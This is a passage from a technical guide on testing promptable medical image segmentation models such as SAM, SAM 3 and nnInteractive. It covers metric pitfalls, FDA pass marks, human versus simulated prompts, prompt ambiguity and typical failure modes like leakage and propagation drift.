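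For long, thin targets such as vessels, they suggest centreline Dice, which checks how much of each mask's central line lies inside the other mask. For cracks, a mask can score highly on this measure and still lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier example, the mask of a 60 millimetre crack has a 5 millimetre gap. All of the mask's central line lies inside the real crack, and 55 of the crack's 60 millimetres lie inside the mask, so the centreline Dice is still about 0.96. The software will nevertheless wrongly accept the part, so the factory has to test the measured length and the resulting decision directly. In their 2025 article, Reinke and colleagues similarly note that clinicians may prefer a simple measure such as liver volume, and they encourage testers to add measures tied to the final use.

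### How pooling hides a missed defect

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if the tester averages it badly. Let TP be the defect pixels that the model marks, FP the sound pixels it marks by mistake, and FN the defect pixels it misses. A common method adds up the pixels from all images before dividing:

pooled IoU = sum of TP / sum of (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose one part has a corroded patch of 10,000 pixels, and the model marks 9,800 of them and nothing else. A second part has a pinhole of 100 pixels, which the model misses completely. The IoU pooled over both images is 9,800/10,100, or 0.97, although the model has passed one of the two defective parts as sound. *Sample-Centric Multi-Task Learning for Detection and Segmentation of Industrial Surface Defects* (Dong, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case in which the model misses the whole defect in one image and the pooled score still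 reaches 95%. Reinke and colleagues found that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, pooled Dice scores over all pixels by default, so this mistake is easy to make.

Dong and colleagues propose calculating the IoU for each sample and then averaging:

sample-level IoU = (1/N) × sum of the IoU of each relevant sample

N is the number of relevant samples, meaning those that have a real defect or in which the model reports one. The two parts above score 0.98 and 0, so the average is 0.49. The calculation excludes sound parts that the model correctly leaves unmarked. Their IoU would be zero divided by zero, and giving them a score of 1 would let a factory raise its result by testing more sound parts. The paper's introduction describes a slightly different version that averages only over parts with real defects, which would leave out false calls. A factory should therefore write down the formula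 it uses.

An average of 0.49 could also mean that the model finds every defect but outlines each one badly. Dong and colleagues therefore add a recall score, the share of defective parts that the model flags at all. Neither figure shows when the model misses a pinhole on a part where it also finds a large patch. If every defect matters, the factory has to count defects as well as parts. Inspectors also need the probability of detection, which is the chance of finding a flaw of a given size.

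### Is expert disagreement a fair ceiling?

Developers often argue, reasonably, that a model is good enough once it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. If two radiologists reach a Dice score of only 0.80 against each other, a model that scores 0.95 against one of them has probably learned that person's habits. Demanding such a score would reward imitation and hold the model to a standard that current practice does not meet. Maier-Hein and colleagues advise reporting how much experts vary, and say that more than one decimal place is often not useful given that variation. Fujifilm's pass mark of 0.951 for bone removal seems more precise than this advice supports.

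But agreement between pairs of experts is not a true ceiling on a model's score. Suppose three experts outline the same spherical tumour with radii of 9, 10 and 11 voxels. Their average Dice score against each other is 0.80. A model that draws a radius of 10 voxels averages 0.90 against the three experts and scores 1.00 against their majority vote, because its outline is in the middle of their range.

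Vague instructions, fatigue and haste also increase disagreement among experts, which makes the test easier to pass if a company uses that disagreement as its standard. Experts can also agree and still be wrong, for instance when the edge of a tumour does not show on the scan. Industry often has a better reference, since a factory can cut open a sample of parts and measure the cracks under a microscope.

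The kind of error also matters, because errors that produce similar Dice scores can have very different consequences for treatment. Three experts may err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel across a department, whereas a model that draws every tumour one millimetre too small makes the same error for every patient.

Expert disagreement is best used by treating the model as one more expert, scoring it against each of the others, and checking whether it disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other. A separate check can show whether its masks are consistently too large or too small. The pass mark should depend on how the masks will be used. If an oncologist would change treatment when a tumour grows by 30%, the error in the measured volume has to be well below 30%, however much the experts disagree. If the experts cannot measure that accurately, the task may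 need better scans or a different measurement.

### A pass mark in practice: Contour ProtégéAI

A company can also set its pass mark by comparison with an existing method, using a non-inferiority test to show that its product is not worse by more than a stated margin. The FDA (2023) summary for an earlier version of Contour ProtégéAI, K223774, describes one such test in detail. The software is a specialist model with a fixed list of organs, so the test needed no prompts, but the method would also work for a promptable model.

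MIM Software trained the model on 326 CT images from 37 clinical sites and tested it on a pool of 819 images from 10 other institutions. It compared the model with an older atlas method, which fits labelled scans onto the new patient's scan. MIM built the atlases from the same training images, so neither method had an advantage in data. For each organ, the lower 95% confidence bound of the model's Dice score had to be above the atlas's average minus 0.1. MIM planned to remove any organ on which the model did significantly worse than the atlas.

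Every listed organ passed, but the passes mean very different things:

| Structure | Atlas average | Bound must exceed | New model's average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder (pelvis model) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Left lens of the eye | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Spinal cord (head and neck model) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Optic chiasm | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Cricoid cartilage | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

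The bladder result is a clear improvement, but the model passed on the spinal cord with a lower average score than the atlas. For the cricoid, a ring of cartilage in the throat, even a model that returned an empty mask for every patient would have passed, because Dice scores cannot fall below zero. The fixed margin of 0.1 therefore has the same weakness as a fixed pass mark, and a minimum score for each organ would have exposed that weakness.

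When two methods both score 0.03, there may also be a problem with the references. Experts redrew the outlines on the training images to follow published guidelines, and if the test references followed another convention, both methods would score badly. The summary does not explain how MIM prepared the test references or how far experts disagreed. For four structures, including the bowel, MIM scored only the slices that contained the reference mask, so anything the model segmented above or below those slices did not count.

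The 2026 test of Contour ProtégéAI+ is better in several ways. MIM added the average distance between the boundaries, with a margin of 2 millimetres, and cited Maier-Hein and colleagues to support pairing it with Dice. It also asked users to rate the masks from 1 (unusable) to 5 (usable as they are), and counted an average of 3 or more as a pass. Each organ had to pass at least two of the three tests.

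Dice scores are not a reliable way to compare segmentation quality across organs. The left cochlea, a tiny structure in the inner ear, had a Dice score of only 0.20 but a user rating of 4.75, while the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, had a Dice score of 0.62 and a rating of 2.6. The chiasm still qualified because it passed the two comparisons with the atlas. A hospital might reasonably want a poor user rating to disqualify a structure regardless of its other results.

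For organs that MIM adds later, the FDA has accepted minimum Dice scores of 0.5 for small structures, 0.65 for medium ones and 0.8 for large ones. The lower minimums for smaller structures account for the effect in the sphere example. The boundary limit is 3 millimetres for all sizes, which is generous for a structure like the lens of the eye, only about 4 millimetres thick.

### Testing once

Before the test, the tester freezes the model version, the prompting instructions, the scoring code and the acceptance criterion. Any tuning uses data outside the test set. Archit and colleagues, for example, used a separate validation set to choose their settings for propagating masks through 3D scans.

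Repeating the test until a model passes defeats the test's purpose, because an inadequate model can pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 10% chance of passing and the results are independent, a company that tests five such versions has a 41% chance of seeing at least one pass. A company can use the test images its model failed on to improve the model, but those images then become development data, and the next version needs a new test set. This is expensive when three experts have to outline every target, so it makes sense to collect more scans than the first test needs and keep some unseen for later tests.

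## Testing how far the result depends on the prompt

A promptable model can produce a different mask of the same scan for every prompt, whereas a specialist model produces only one. Two radiologists who click on different parts of the same tumour may therefore get different volumes, so a test has to cover the model together with the people who will prompt it.

Most published scores come from prompts that a program computes from the reference mask, for instance by drawing the tightest possible box around it or clicking on the point furthest from its edge. These are reference prompts, whereas human prompts come from people who cannot see the reference mask. Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, point out that nearly all the high scores reported for SAM relied on reference prompts. Clinics rarely have such prompts, because they would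 need the correct mask to compute them, and with that mask they would not need the model.

Programs usually simulate the corrections too. In Gong and colleagues' tests, a program compared the model's mask with the reference mask, found the largest error and clicked deep inside it. *UniPro* (2026) uses a similar method and describes it as the standard protocol. A radiologist has to find the error by scrolling through the slices, and may miss it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not reproduce real users' imprecision or their decisions about when to stop. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that simulated users don't get tired and cannot reveal anchoring, the tendency to accept an outline because it is already on the screen.

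Reference prompts are still useful to developers, who can use them to easily compare many versions of a model under identical conditions. But a hospital can't assume its own staff will get the same scores.

### Twenty students and 49 scans

Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting with the human-touch*, measured the difference for bones and metal implants. They collected 49 CT scans of the wrist, lower leg, shoulder and hip, and chose 404 slices to place prompts on. They first ran 11 models with reference prompts, then kept the smallest of the best performers in each category for the human test. These were versions of SAM, SAM 2.1, MedicoSAM, ScribblePrompt, MedSAM2 and nnInteractive.

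Twenty medical students then placed boxes and points by the same rules as the program. They practised with feedback until they followed the rules consistently. In the main study, each student marked 600 slices, including 230 undisclosed repeats. Placing a point took about 4 seconds and a box about 11.

The students were fairly accurate. Their points were typically 1.5 millimetres from the reference points, and their boxes had a median IoU of 0.91 with the reference boxes. They tended to draw boxes about a millimetre too wide and too tall. They also left about 4% of the structures unmarked, and a hospital should count such omissions separately.

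Masks from the students' prompts scored slightly worse than masks from reference prompts. The table gives the average drop in Dice points (hundredths of a Dice score), with the standard deviation across samples in brackets.

| Prompt | Drop in 2D | Drop in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2.7 (6.1) | 1.8 (5.8) |
| Point | 1.3 (5.8) | 0.8 (7.4) |
| Box and point | 2.6 (5.8) | 0.6 (4.5) |

The overall average drop was 2.1 points in 2D, where the model outlines only the prompted slice, and 1.1 points in 3D, where it extends the mask through the scan. Despite the smaller drop, the best score with reference prompts was lower in 3D (0.80) than in 2D (0.92), and many of the 3D errors came from the mask spreading into neighbouring structures.

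Scores fell less with point prompts than with box prompts, but the point scores started lower. With the students' prompts, the best 2D model scored 0.84 from points and 0.88 from boxes, so boxes were still the better choice.

Human prompts can also reveal differences between models that score the same with reference boxes. MedicoSAM and a version of SAM 2.1 both scored 0.91 in 2D with reference boxes, but with the students' boxes MedicoSAM lost 3.4 points and SAM 2.1 lost 2.1.

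### Does a drop of two points matter?

On average, the type of prompt affected the score more than who placed it. With reference prompts, nnInteractive scored 0.69 when given a point and 0.76 when given a point and a box. A researcher who wants the average bone volume of a thousand patients could reasonably ignore a drop of 0.02.

For a single patient, the spread of the drops in score matters more than their average. If the drops were normally distributed with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 6, about 9% of masks would lose more than 10 points, and 37% would score better with the human prompt. The real distribution may be more skewed, with many masks hardly changing and a few failing badly.

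In one such failure, shown by Magg and colleagues, a student marked the same wrist scan twice in almost the same places, and SAM 2.1 produced two 3D masks with a Dice score of only 0.73. If one mask lay entirely inside the other, the outer mask's volume would be about 76% larger. An oncologist who saw that difference between two scans of a tumour would conclude that it had grown. In a similar example with nnInteractive, the two masks had a Dice score of 0.99.

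The students had the most trouble placing points on the hip bones and the tibia. Their median errors on the hip bones ranged from 2.1 to 7.5 millimetres, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres on the wrist bones. The hip often looks like an hourglass on a slice, so it is hard to see which point is furthest from the edge.

The students' boxes were least accurate around metal implants. Individual students' median IoU ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 for implants in the femur, but 17 of the 20 students exceeded 0.90 on the wrist. Small targets are harder partly because the same error lowers IoU more. A box that is one millimetre too large on every side has an IoU of 0.83 with a 20 millimetre square, but 0.96 with a 100 millimetre square. These figures describe the prompts, and Magg and colleagues did not report how much the masks worsened for each structure, so a hospital that segments implants would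 have to measure that itself.

### Stability within and between users

Magg and colleagues also tested whether masks differed more when the prompts were further apart. They first compared each student's two attempts at the same slice, for 13 combinations of model and prompt type. In 11 combinations, larger differences between the prompts went with larger differences between the masks. The exceptions were nnInteractive with a box and a point, and the smallest version of SAM 2.1 with a single point in 3D.

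They then compared prompts from different students and found that no model was stable across all the students. SAM 2.1 was sensitive even to the differences between the most typical student's prompts and the others'. nnInteractive was stable across the few students whose prompts were closest to everyone else's, but not across the rest of those tested.

A model can be unstable even when the differences between its masks do not correlate with the distance between prompts. When the same student prompted SAM 2.1 twice with a point in 3D, the two masks had an average Dice score of 0.80 against each other, among the lowest in the study, but the distance between the prompts did not predict how much the masks differed. Magg and colleagues therefore advise reading the correlation alongside the accuracy and consistency of the masks. On that basis, they prefer nnInteractive with a box and a point, whose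 repeated masks had an average Dice score of 0.88.

The study is a limited guide to hospital use. Bones are easier to outline than tumours, so radiologists might disagree more on tumours than these students did on bones. Unlike most users, the students also could not see the model's mask and correct it.

### Corrections and the number of prompts

Human prompts can outperform simulated ones when people see the masks and correct them. Dong, Chi and colleagues tested SAM on lung nodules in images from 1,179 patients, with five people giving prompts: a senior radiologist, a medical student and three people with no medical background, who received 90 minutes of training. With one round of prompting and no feedback, human and simulated prompts both had a Dice score of 0.65. When the people could see each mask and add clicks, they reached 0.85, while repeated simulated prompts reached only 0.75.

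Reference prompts do not always overstate a model's performance. A person can learn from the model's mistakes. In one example, the radiologist segmented the same scan seven times, needing 14 prompts at first but only three by the sixth attempt. The people also kept prompting until they were satisfied, so some of their advantage may have come from persistence rather than better clicks.

The number of prompts can matter far more than who places them. In *MISeg-Agent* (2026), participants placed points on 120 CT cases. nnInteractive scored 0.69 with one point per scan, 0.91 with five and 0.93 with ten. ScribblePrompt scored 0.16 with ten points and reached 0.72 only with a point on every target slice, about 96 per scan. A published score is hard to interpret without the number of prompts used.

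More prompts do not help every model. Magg and colleagues found that using reference boxes on several slices instead of one raised nnInteractive's score from 0.76 to 0.90 but lowered the score of one version of SAM 2.1 from 0.66 to 0.60. A hospital therefore has to test a model with the number of prompts its staff will use.

### Rough masks as prompts

Some models also accept a rough mask as a prompt. The mask may come from another model, from an older scan aligned to the new one, or from the model's own previous output. These masks often contain errors, and a good model should correct them.

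Chattopadhyay, Demir and Niethammer (2026), in *On the Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models*, tested this on 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled structures. They altered the reference masks in four ways and gave them to nnInteractive and SAM-Med3D, a version of SAM for 3D scans:

- They grew the mask by one to eight voxels in every direction.
- They shrank it by the same amounts.
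- They hollowed it out, leaving a shell one to eight voxels thick.
- They shifted it by up to three voxels along each axis.

Both models performed best with the hollow masks, which kept the correct outer edge. nnInteractive filled in the hole. When the mask was too large or too small, nnInteractive tended to repeat the error. This is a problem for a department that uses nnInteractive to correct another model's drafts, because if a draft cuts off the edge of an organ, the edge may still be missing from nnInteractive's output.

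Shrunken masks worsened the results more than enlarged ones did. Part of this difference may arise because the Dice score penalizes masks that are too small more than masks that are too large.

Changes to the mask affected scores much less for large organs. Scores for the liver barely fell when the mask grew or shrank by up to five voxels, while those for the spleen, kidney and gallbladder fell sooner. Scores also fell more for the irregularly shaped pancreas and the tube-shaped aorta. Shifting the mask lowered nnInteractive's scores most on small or irregular structures such as the adrenal glands and the oesophagus.

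Much of this is due to organ size, since the same change in voxels affects a far larger share of a small organ. The comparison is still realistic, because software that fits an old scan onto a new one can be off by several millimetres whatever the size of the organ.

SAM-Med3D looked steadier than nnInteractive, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that cropping may explain some of that steadiness. They followed SAM-Med3D's standard procedure, which crops the scan around the target before passing it to the model. SAM-Med3D was also clearly less accurate when the masks were perfect. Testers should therefore report accuracy and stability together, and check whether any step before the model uses the correct answer.

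The altered masks were artificial, with the same change on every side. A real draft mask might be right around most of an organ but badly wrong where the organ touches its neighbour. A hospital can run a more realistic test with drafts from the software it already has.

### Ambiguity and sensitivity

Masks can vary because users disagree about where the target is, or because they agree but draw slightly different boxes. In *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI*, Germani, Nyangoh-Timoh and colleagues (2026) call the first prompt ambiguity and the second local sensitivity, and separate them with a standard formula for variance.

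Let S(I, B) be the model's output for image I and box B, which is a probability for each pixel. B varies over all the boxes that a competent user might draw, and Δ is a small random change to the box, known as jitter. Then:

variance of the output = E_B[ Var_Δ( S(I, B + Δ) ) ] + Var_B( E_Δ[ S(I, B + Δ) ] )

E is an average and Var is a variance. The first term on the right side is local sensitivity, which is how much the output varies when one box moves slightly, averaged over the plausible boxes. The second term is prompt ambiguity, which is how much the average output differs from one plausible box to another. For small jitters, Germani and colleagues simplify the ambiguity term to Var_B( S(I, B) ).

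Take a single pixel at the blurred edge of a uterus. One doctor draws a box that includes the blurred area (box A), and another draws a tighter one (box B). A tester jitters each box twice and records the probability that the model gives the pixel:

| Box | Jitter 1 | Jitter 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

Local sensitivity is the average of the two variances, (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025. Prompt ambiguity is the variance of the two averages, 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.0625. Their sum, 0.0875, equals the variance of all four probabilities.

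Ambiguity causes 71% of the variance here, so switching to a model unaffected by jitter would remove less than a third of it. The hospital would do better to agree on where the uterus ends and write that into its instructions. If sensitivity to jitter had caused most of the variance, the remedy would be a different model, a different type of prompt or more corrections.

#### The stability margin

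Germani and colleagues express local sensitivity as a stability margin, the smallest change to the prompt that alters the mask by an unacceptable amount:

g(I, b, δ) = average difference between the mask from box b and the masks from b after jitters of size δ

stability margin = the smallest δ for which g(I, b, δ) ≥ τ

The tolerance τ is the largest acceptable difference between masks, and Germani and colleagues set it at 0.1. Suppose that moving a box by 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels changes the mask by 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 on average. The measured margin is then 4 pixels, the smallest tested shift that changes the mask by at least 0.1, although the true threshold could be anywhere between 2 and 4 pixels.

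The margin is useful when the tester compares it with how much real users' prompts vary. A margin of 4 pixels is ample for a radiologist whose repeated boxes typically differ by 1 pixel, but the model is too sensitive for one whose boxes typically differ by 5. Calculating the margin doesn't require a reference mask, so jittering prompts could also provide a warning signal during routine use.

A mask can have a wide margin and still be wrong. For example, a model could be perfectly stable while outlining the bladder every time someone draws a box around the uterus.

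Germani and colleagues tested MedSAM and MobileSAM, a small version of SAM, on pelvic MRI scans from two groups of women, outlining the uterus in one group and the bladder in the other. Images with more ambiguity tended to have lower Dice scores. For MobileSAM, the correlation was −0.45 for the bladder and −0.30 for the uterus, both too weak to identify individual bad masks reliably. The evidence on the margin is less clear, because the paper's text and table give opposite signs for the margin's correlation with Dice on the uterus scans.

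They also measured ambiguity with a small network rather than with boxes from several users. The network was trained on one reference box per slice to predict which boxes were plausible for an image. The network's prediction might be uncertain even when experts would agree on where to put the box. A hospital that has several people prompt the same scans can use their actual boxes in the formula instead.

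### Phrases as prompts

When the prompt is a phrase, nobody has to place a click or a box, but the model has to find the target itself. Reference boxes hide this difficulty because they already show where the target is. In *Medical SAM3*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that these boxes reduce the task to refining an edge.

In one test, SAM 3 had no medical training and was given only the name of the target, and its results varied widely. Its average Dice score was 0.54 on one group of ten datasets and 0.12 on another group of seven. Scores on individual datasets ranged from zero on two sets of bowel polyps to 0.86 on a set of retinal photographs. Further training on medical images raised the group averages to 0.77 and 0.74, so phrase prompts can work much better after this training.

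In *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images*, Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026) compared phrases and boxes as prompts for the same lesions. They gave unmodified SAM 3 the word "lesion", a box around one example lesion, or both. In a separate test, they drew a box around every lesion on every slice. All the boxes came from the reference masks.

| Target | Word | Example | Word and example | Box around every lesion |
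|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain metastases, MRI | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Stroke lesions, MRI | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Lung tumours, CT | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Liver tumours, CT | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Pancreatic tumours, CT | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The right-hand column alone could mislead a buyer into thinking that SAM 3 was ready to find pancreatic tumours. The columns with an example also overstate its ability to find them, because when a slice contains only one tumour, the example box already gives its location. To test whether SAM 3 can find other lesions from an example, a tester should score only the lesions outside the example box.

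"Lesion" is also a vague word, and Xu and colleagues tried no other. The choice of word can greatly change the result. *MedSAM3* reports that the unmodified SAM 3 scored zero on a set of microscope images when prompted with "nuclei" but 0.68 when prompted with "cell", though the targets were the same nuclei. When prompted with "liver", it often outlined the lungs.

A test of phrases should therefore cover the terms that staff type, including synonyms, plurals, abbreviations and spelling mistakes. It should also include images without the target. The tester should count empty results separately from masks in the wrong place, because both can score zero but users will notice them in different ways. A company can avoid much of this work by replacing the text field with a short menu of tested phrases.

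### A protocol for testing with people

The imaginary product for measuring liver metastases lets a radiologist draw one box and add up to five correcting clicks. A suitable test of its prompts might look like this:

Ten radiologists from the hospitals that will use the product each use it to segment the same 80 tumours, 30 of which are less than 20 millimetres across. The radiologists receive the same training as future users, and none of them helped to draw the reference masks. Three weeks later, each radiologist segments 30 of the 80 tumours again, in a new order and without seeing the earlier results. The product passes if the tumour volumes from the first and second segmentations differ by less than 15% in at least 95% of the repeats, and if every radiologist's masks meet the acceptance criterion for accuracy.

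At one minute per tumour, this takes each radiologist just under two hours. The numbers are examples, and a company would have to justify its own.

The people who place prompts in the test should resemble the intended users. If nurses will place the prompts in practice, results from radiologists are weak evidence of how the product will perform. The test should exclude anyone who drew the reference masks, since they may remember the correct outline.

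Ten people are enough to reveal fairly common habits. If one user in five draws boxes in a way the model handles badly, a group of five has a 67% chance of including such a user, and a group of ten has an 89% chance. A department with only six radiologists can test them all. Adding people does not make up for having too few tumours, because ten radiologists segmenting the same 80 tumours still test the model on only 80.

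The tester can separate each radiologist's inconsistency from differences between radiologists by applying the variance formula directly to the measured volumes, using each radiologist's repeated measurements in place of the jitter.

Users should decide when to stop, within the permitted number of clicks, because a simulated user that always makes five clicks cannot show whether real users would stop too early. In *IMVS* (2026), nine residents corrected masks until they were satisfied, and the accepted masks had an average Dice score of 0.885.

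The test report should contain:

- the score after the first prompt and after the final correction, with the number of prompts and the time taken
- each person's results, including the worst
- the difference between human and reference prompts for each case, and the share of cases in which it exceeds a stated limit
- the difference in volume, or whatever else the product measures, between repeated attempts
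- the targets that people missed or prompted wrongly
- the exact instructions, training and screen layout

If another program places the prompts, the test has to include that program. A factory that uses a detector to draw boxes around cracks should test the segmentation model with the detector's boxes, and count every crack the detector misses as a miss for the whole system.

The tester should also save every prompt. When a new version of the model comes out, the company can run it on the saved first prompts within hours and see whether the masks have changed. It can't reuse the corrections this way, because users chose them in response to the old model's mistakes. If the new version makes different mistakes, people have to make new corrections.

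## Finding the characteristic failures

A model with an average Dice score of 0.80 might draw every mask slightly wrong, or draw four of every five masks perfectly and miss the fifth target completely. These two cases need different safeguards, so a tester has to look at how the model fails as well as how often. Promptable models have several characteristic failures, and a tester can provoke each of them.

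The broadest evidence comes from *Comparing SAM 2 and SAM 3 for Zero-Shot Segmentation* (Chakrabarty and Soni, 2026), which tested both models without training them on medical images. The tests used 16 public datasets of CT, MRI, ultrasound and endoscopy, with 54 kinds of target. They measured three failures: masks that are too large on the prompted slice, masks that continue past the end of the target, and masks that start well but are gradually lost. With click prompts, SAM 3 produced fewer oversized masks than SAM 2 and lost good masks more slowly.

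The scores for individual targets below come from the first version of Chakrabarty and Soni's paper (2025), which described its results as preliminary. They illustrate how the models fail, but a hospital should not treat them as exact failure rates. In that version, the models received prompts only on the first slice or frame.

### The whole organ instead of the tumour

A click on a lung tumour could refer to the tumour, the lung or the whole chest. SAM and its successors were trained mainly on photographs, where most objects have clear edges. In a scan, the clearest edge around the click may be that of the lung or the skin, in which case the mask covers the whole lung or the whole cross-section of the body.

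SAM 3's average Dice score for lung tumours on the prompted slice was 0.19 with one click and 0.77 with a box. A mask that contains the whole tumour scores 0.19 when it is about nine and a half times the tumour's size. The box helps because it rules out most of the larger objects that the click could indicate. Extra clicks helped less than a box. Over the whole scan, SAM 3 scored 0.19 with one click, 0.30 with several and 0.42 with a box.

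A tester can provoke this failure by clicking on small targets inside large organs, then count the masks more than, say, twice the size of the reference mask. The simplest safeguard is to accept only boxes. If the product has to accept clicks, it can ask the user to confirm any mask larger than a plausible target.

### Leaks across a faint boundary

A liver metastasis may differ from the liver around it by only a few shades of grey. Where that difference disappears along part of the border, the mask can extend past the lesion into the surrounding liver. The user sees a bulge or a narrow projection on an otherwise good outline.

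Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, measured how the contrast between an object and its surroundings affects segmentation accuracy. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish an object's texture from the texture just outside it, and used the classifier's accuracy as a measure of contrast. Across several sets of everyday and wildlife images, objects with more contrast tended to get better masks from SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, a version of SAM designed for fine detail. The rank correlation between contrast and IoU averaged 0.65. In a controlled experiment, SAM's accuracy fell as they reduced the contrast of the same objects in eight steps.

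Medical images seem to follow the same pattern. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) found that segmentation models consistently made larger errors when a lesion looked similar to the skin around it.

A tester can therefore sort the test cases by contrast at the border and report results separately for the fifth with the lowest contrast. HD95 can miss a narrow leak, so the report should also include the largest distance between the predicted and reference boundaries. Users who notice a leak can often stop it with a click that marks the leaked area as background.

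### Past the end of the target

SAM 2 normally keeps seven slices in memory, the prompted one and six recent ones. Just past the end of a kidney, all seven still show the kidney, and the model may continue the mask onto whatever looks most similar. *Accelerating Volumetric Medical Image Annotation via Short-Long Memory SAM 2* (Chen, Yildiz and colleagues, 2025) shows an MRI scan in which the kidney mask moved onto the spleen and stopped only at the much darker lung. In CT scans, masks of the thigh bone continued onto the hip bone.

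This failure is hard to see on a single slice, because the mask may neatly outline a real organ, and it is also easy to miss in a test. Chen and colleagues scored slices with and without the target separately, giving a slice without the target 1 if the model left it empty and 0 if it didn't. In the kidney example, SAM 2 scored about as well as an improved model while the kidney was visible, then dropped to zero. Scoring only the slices that contain the reference mask, as MIM Software does for some organs, would hide this failure completely.

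Chen and colleagues' improved model has a second memory that holds only the most recent slice. They trained both models further on five annotated scans for each task. The second memory raised the average Dice score from 0.69 to 0.83, and the score for the thigh bone from 0.63 to 0.96. It made almost no difference for the spleen on CT, where both models scored 0.96.

A hospital usually can't change the memory of a product it has bought. It can instead have the user mark the target's first and last slices, as in MedSAM2's annotation workflow.

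### Gradual loss of a good mask

During propagation, each mask depends on earlier ones, so small errors accumulate. For example, if each mask were 98% as accurate as the one before, accuracy would fall to about 55% of its starting value after 30 slices. The mask may shrink, develop ragged edges or shift to a neighbouring organ.

SAM 3 scored 0.78 on the prompted slice but only 0.47 over the whole scan when given a box around the left adrenal gland, a small gland above the kidney. Even when Chakrabarty and Soni supplied the reference mask of the pancreas on the first CT slice, SAM 2 scored only 0.27 over the scan and SAM 3 only 0.34.

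A model can also lose its target suddenly. *A Short Review and Evaluation of SAM2's Performance* (2024) gives an example in which a user clicked on the spleen, but SAM 2 outlined the liver on the next slice. The masks on all the remaining slices in that direction were wrong.

The choice of starting slice explains part of the problem. *Segment anything model 2* (2024), an early medical evaluation of the model, notes that the first slice usually shows only the edge of an organ and that the organ's shape then changes quickly. The scores above may therefore underestimate what a radiologist would get by starting where the target is largest. For breast tumours on MRI, *Towards Affordable Tumor Segmentation and Visualization for 3D Breast MRI Using SAM2* (2025) found that propagating outward from the central slice was more stable than starting at either end.

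Another safeguard is to prompt the model again before the mask gets worse. *Systematic Evaluation and Guidelines for Segment Anything Model in Surgical Video Analysis* (2025) tests this on surgical videos by restarting SAM 2 with new prompts at intervals. However, *Automatic Segmentation of 3D CT scans with SAM2 using a zero-shot approach* (2026) found that stored prompts from distant slices often made results worse. This may be why one version of SAM 2.1 did worse with extra boxes in Magg and colleagues' study.

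To choose the interval between prompts, a tester can plot each slice's Dice score against its distance from the nearest prompt. If the score becomes unacceptable after ten slices, prompts twenty slices apart would keep every slice within ten slices of a prompt. The tester would still need to confirm that the scores are acceptable with that many prompts.

### SAM 2 or SAM 3

A new model can reduce one failure and worsen another. The table shows average whole-scan Dice scores from Chakrabarty and Soni's first version.

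| Target | SAM 2, click | SAM 3, click | SAM 2, box | SAM 3, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, CT | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Spleen, CT | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Left kidney, CT | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Lung tumour, CT | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Bladder, MRI | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Left carotid artery, ultrasound | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

SAM 3 usually did better than SAM 2 when prompted with a click. When prompted with a box, SAM 2 did better on compact organs such as the spleen and kidneys, while SAM 3 did better on the liver and many blood vessels.

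The bladder and the carotid artery are the most worrying cases. Given a box prompt, SAM 3 outlined the bladder well on the prompted slice but failed to follow it on other slices, and SAM 2 did the same with the artery. A hospital that scored only the prompted slice would have missed both failures. If it had then replaced SAM 2 with SAM 3, the average bladder score would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.07.

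The final paper recommends SAM 3 for most medical tasks but finds that SAM 2 propagates some targets better. On ultrasound and endoscopy, SAM 3 outperformed SAM 2 even with box and mask prompts.

Other comparisons also suggest that SAM 3 is better mostly at producing the first mask. When Xu and colleagues drew a box around every lesion on every slice, so that neither model had to propagate masks, SAM 3 had the higher Dice score on 10 of 13 datasets. In *More than Segmentation* (2025), which tested the models on robotic surgery, SAM 3 was better overall but slightly worse than SAM 2 in two of the single-click tests, and boxes did not reliably improve its results on video.

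### A mask where there is no target

SAM returns a mask even when a radiologist clicks on a harmless shadow, and text prompts can cause the same failure. In some medical models, a language model produces a special token that triggers a mask decoder. *MedVeriSeg* (2026) reports that these models almost always produce this token, even when the image doesn't contain the structure the user named. The resulting mask may look like that of a real tumour.

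Similar-looking objects make a harder test than empty images. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) describes edited photographs in which an object keeps its outline but has a different surface, material or setting. Each test pairs a correct phrase with a misleading one. When given the misleading phrase, the models sometimes still outlined the object accurately and with high confidence. A medical version could use the prompt "tumour" on scans that contain only cysts.

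The test set also needs healthy scans, and more than a tester might expect. Even if the model correctly draws nothing on 60 healthy scans, the true rate of false masks could be almost 5%.

*MedVeriSeg* proposes checking whether the named target is present before the model outlines anything. A simpler safeguard is to have a clinician confirm the finding first and use the model only to outline it. This suits the imaginary liver product, whose intended use already excludes detecting tumours.

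### Small, thin and branching targets

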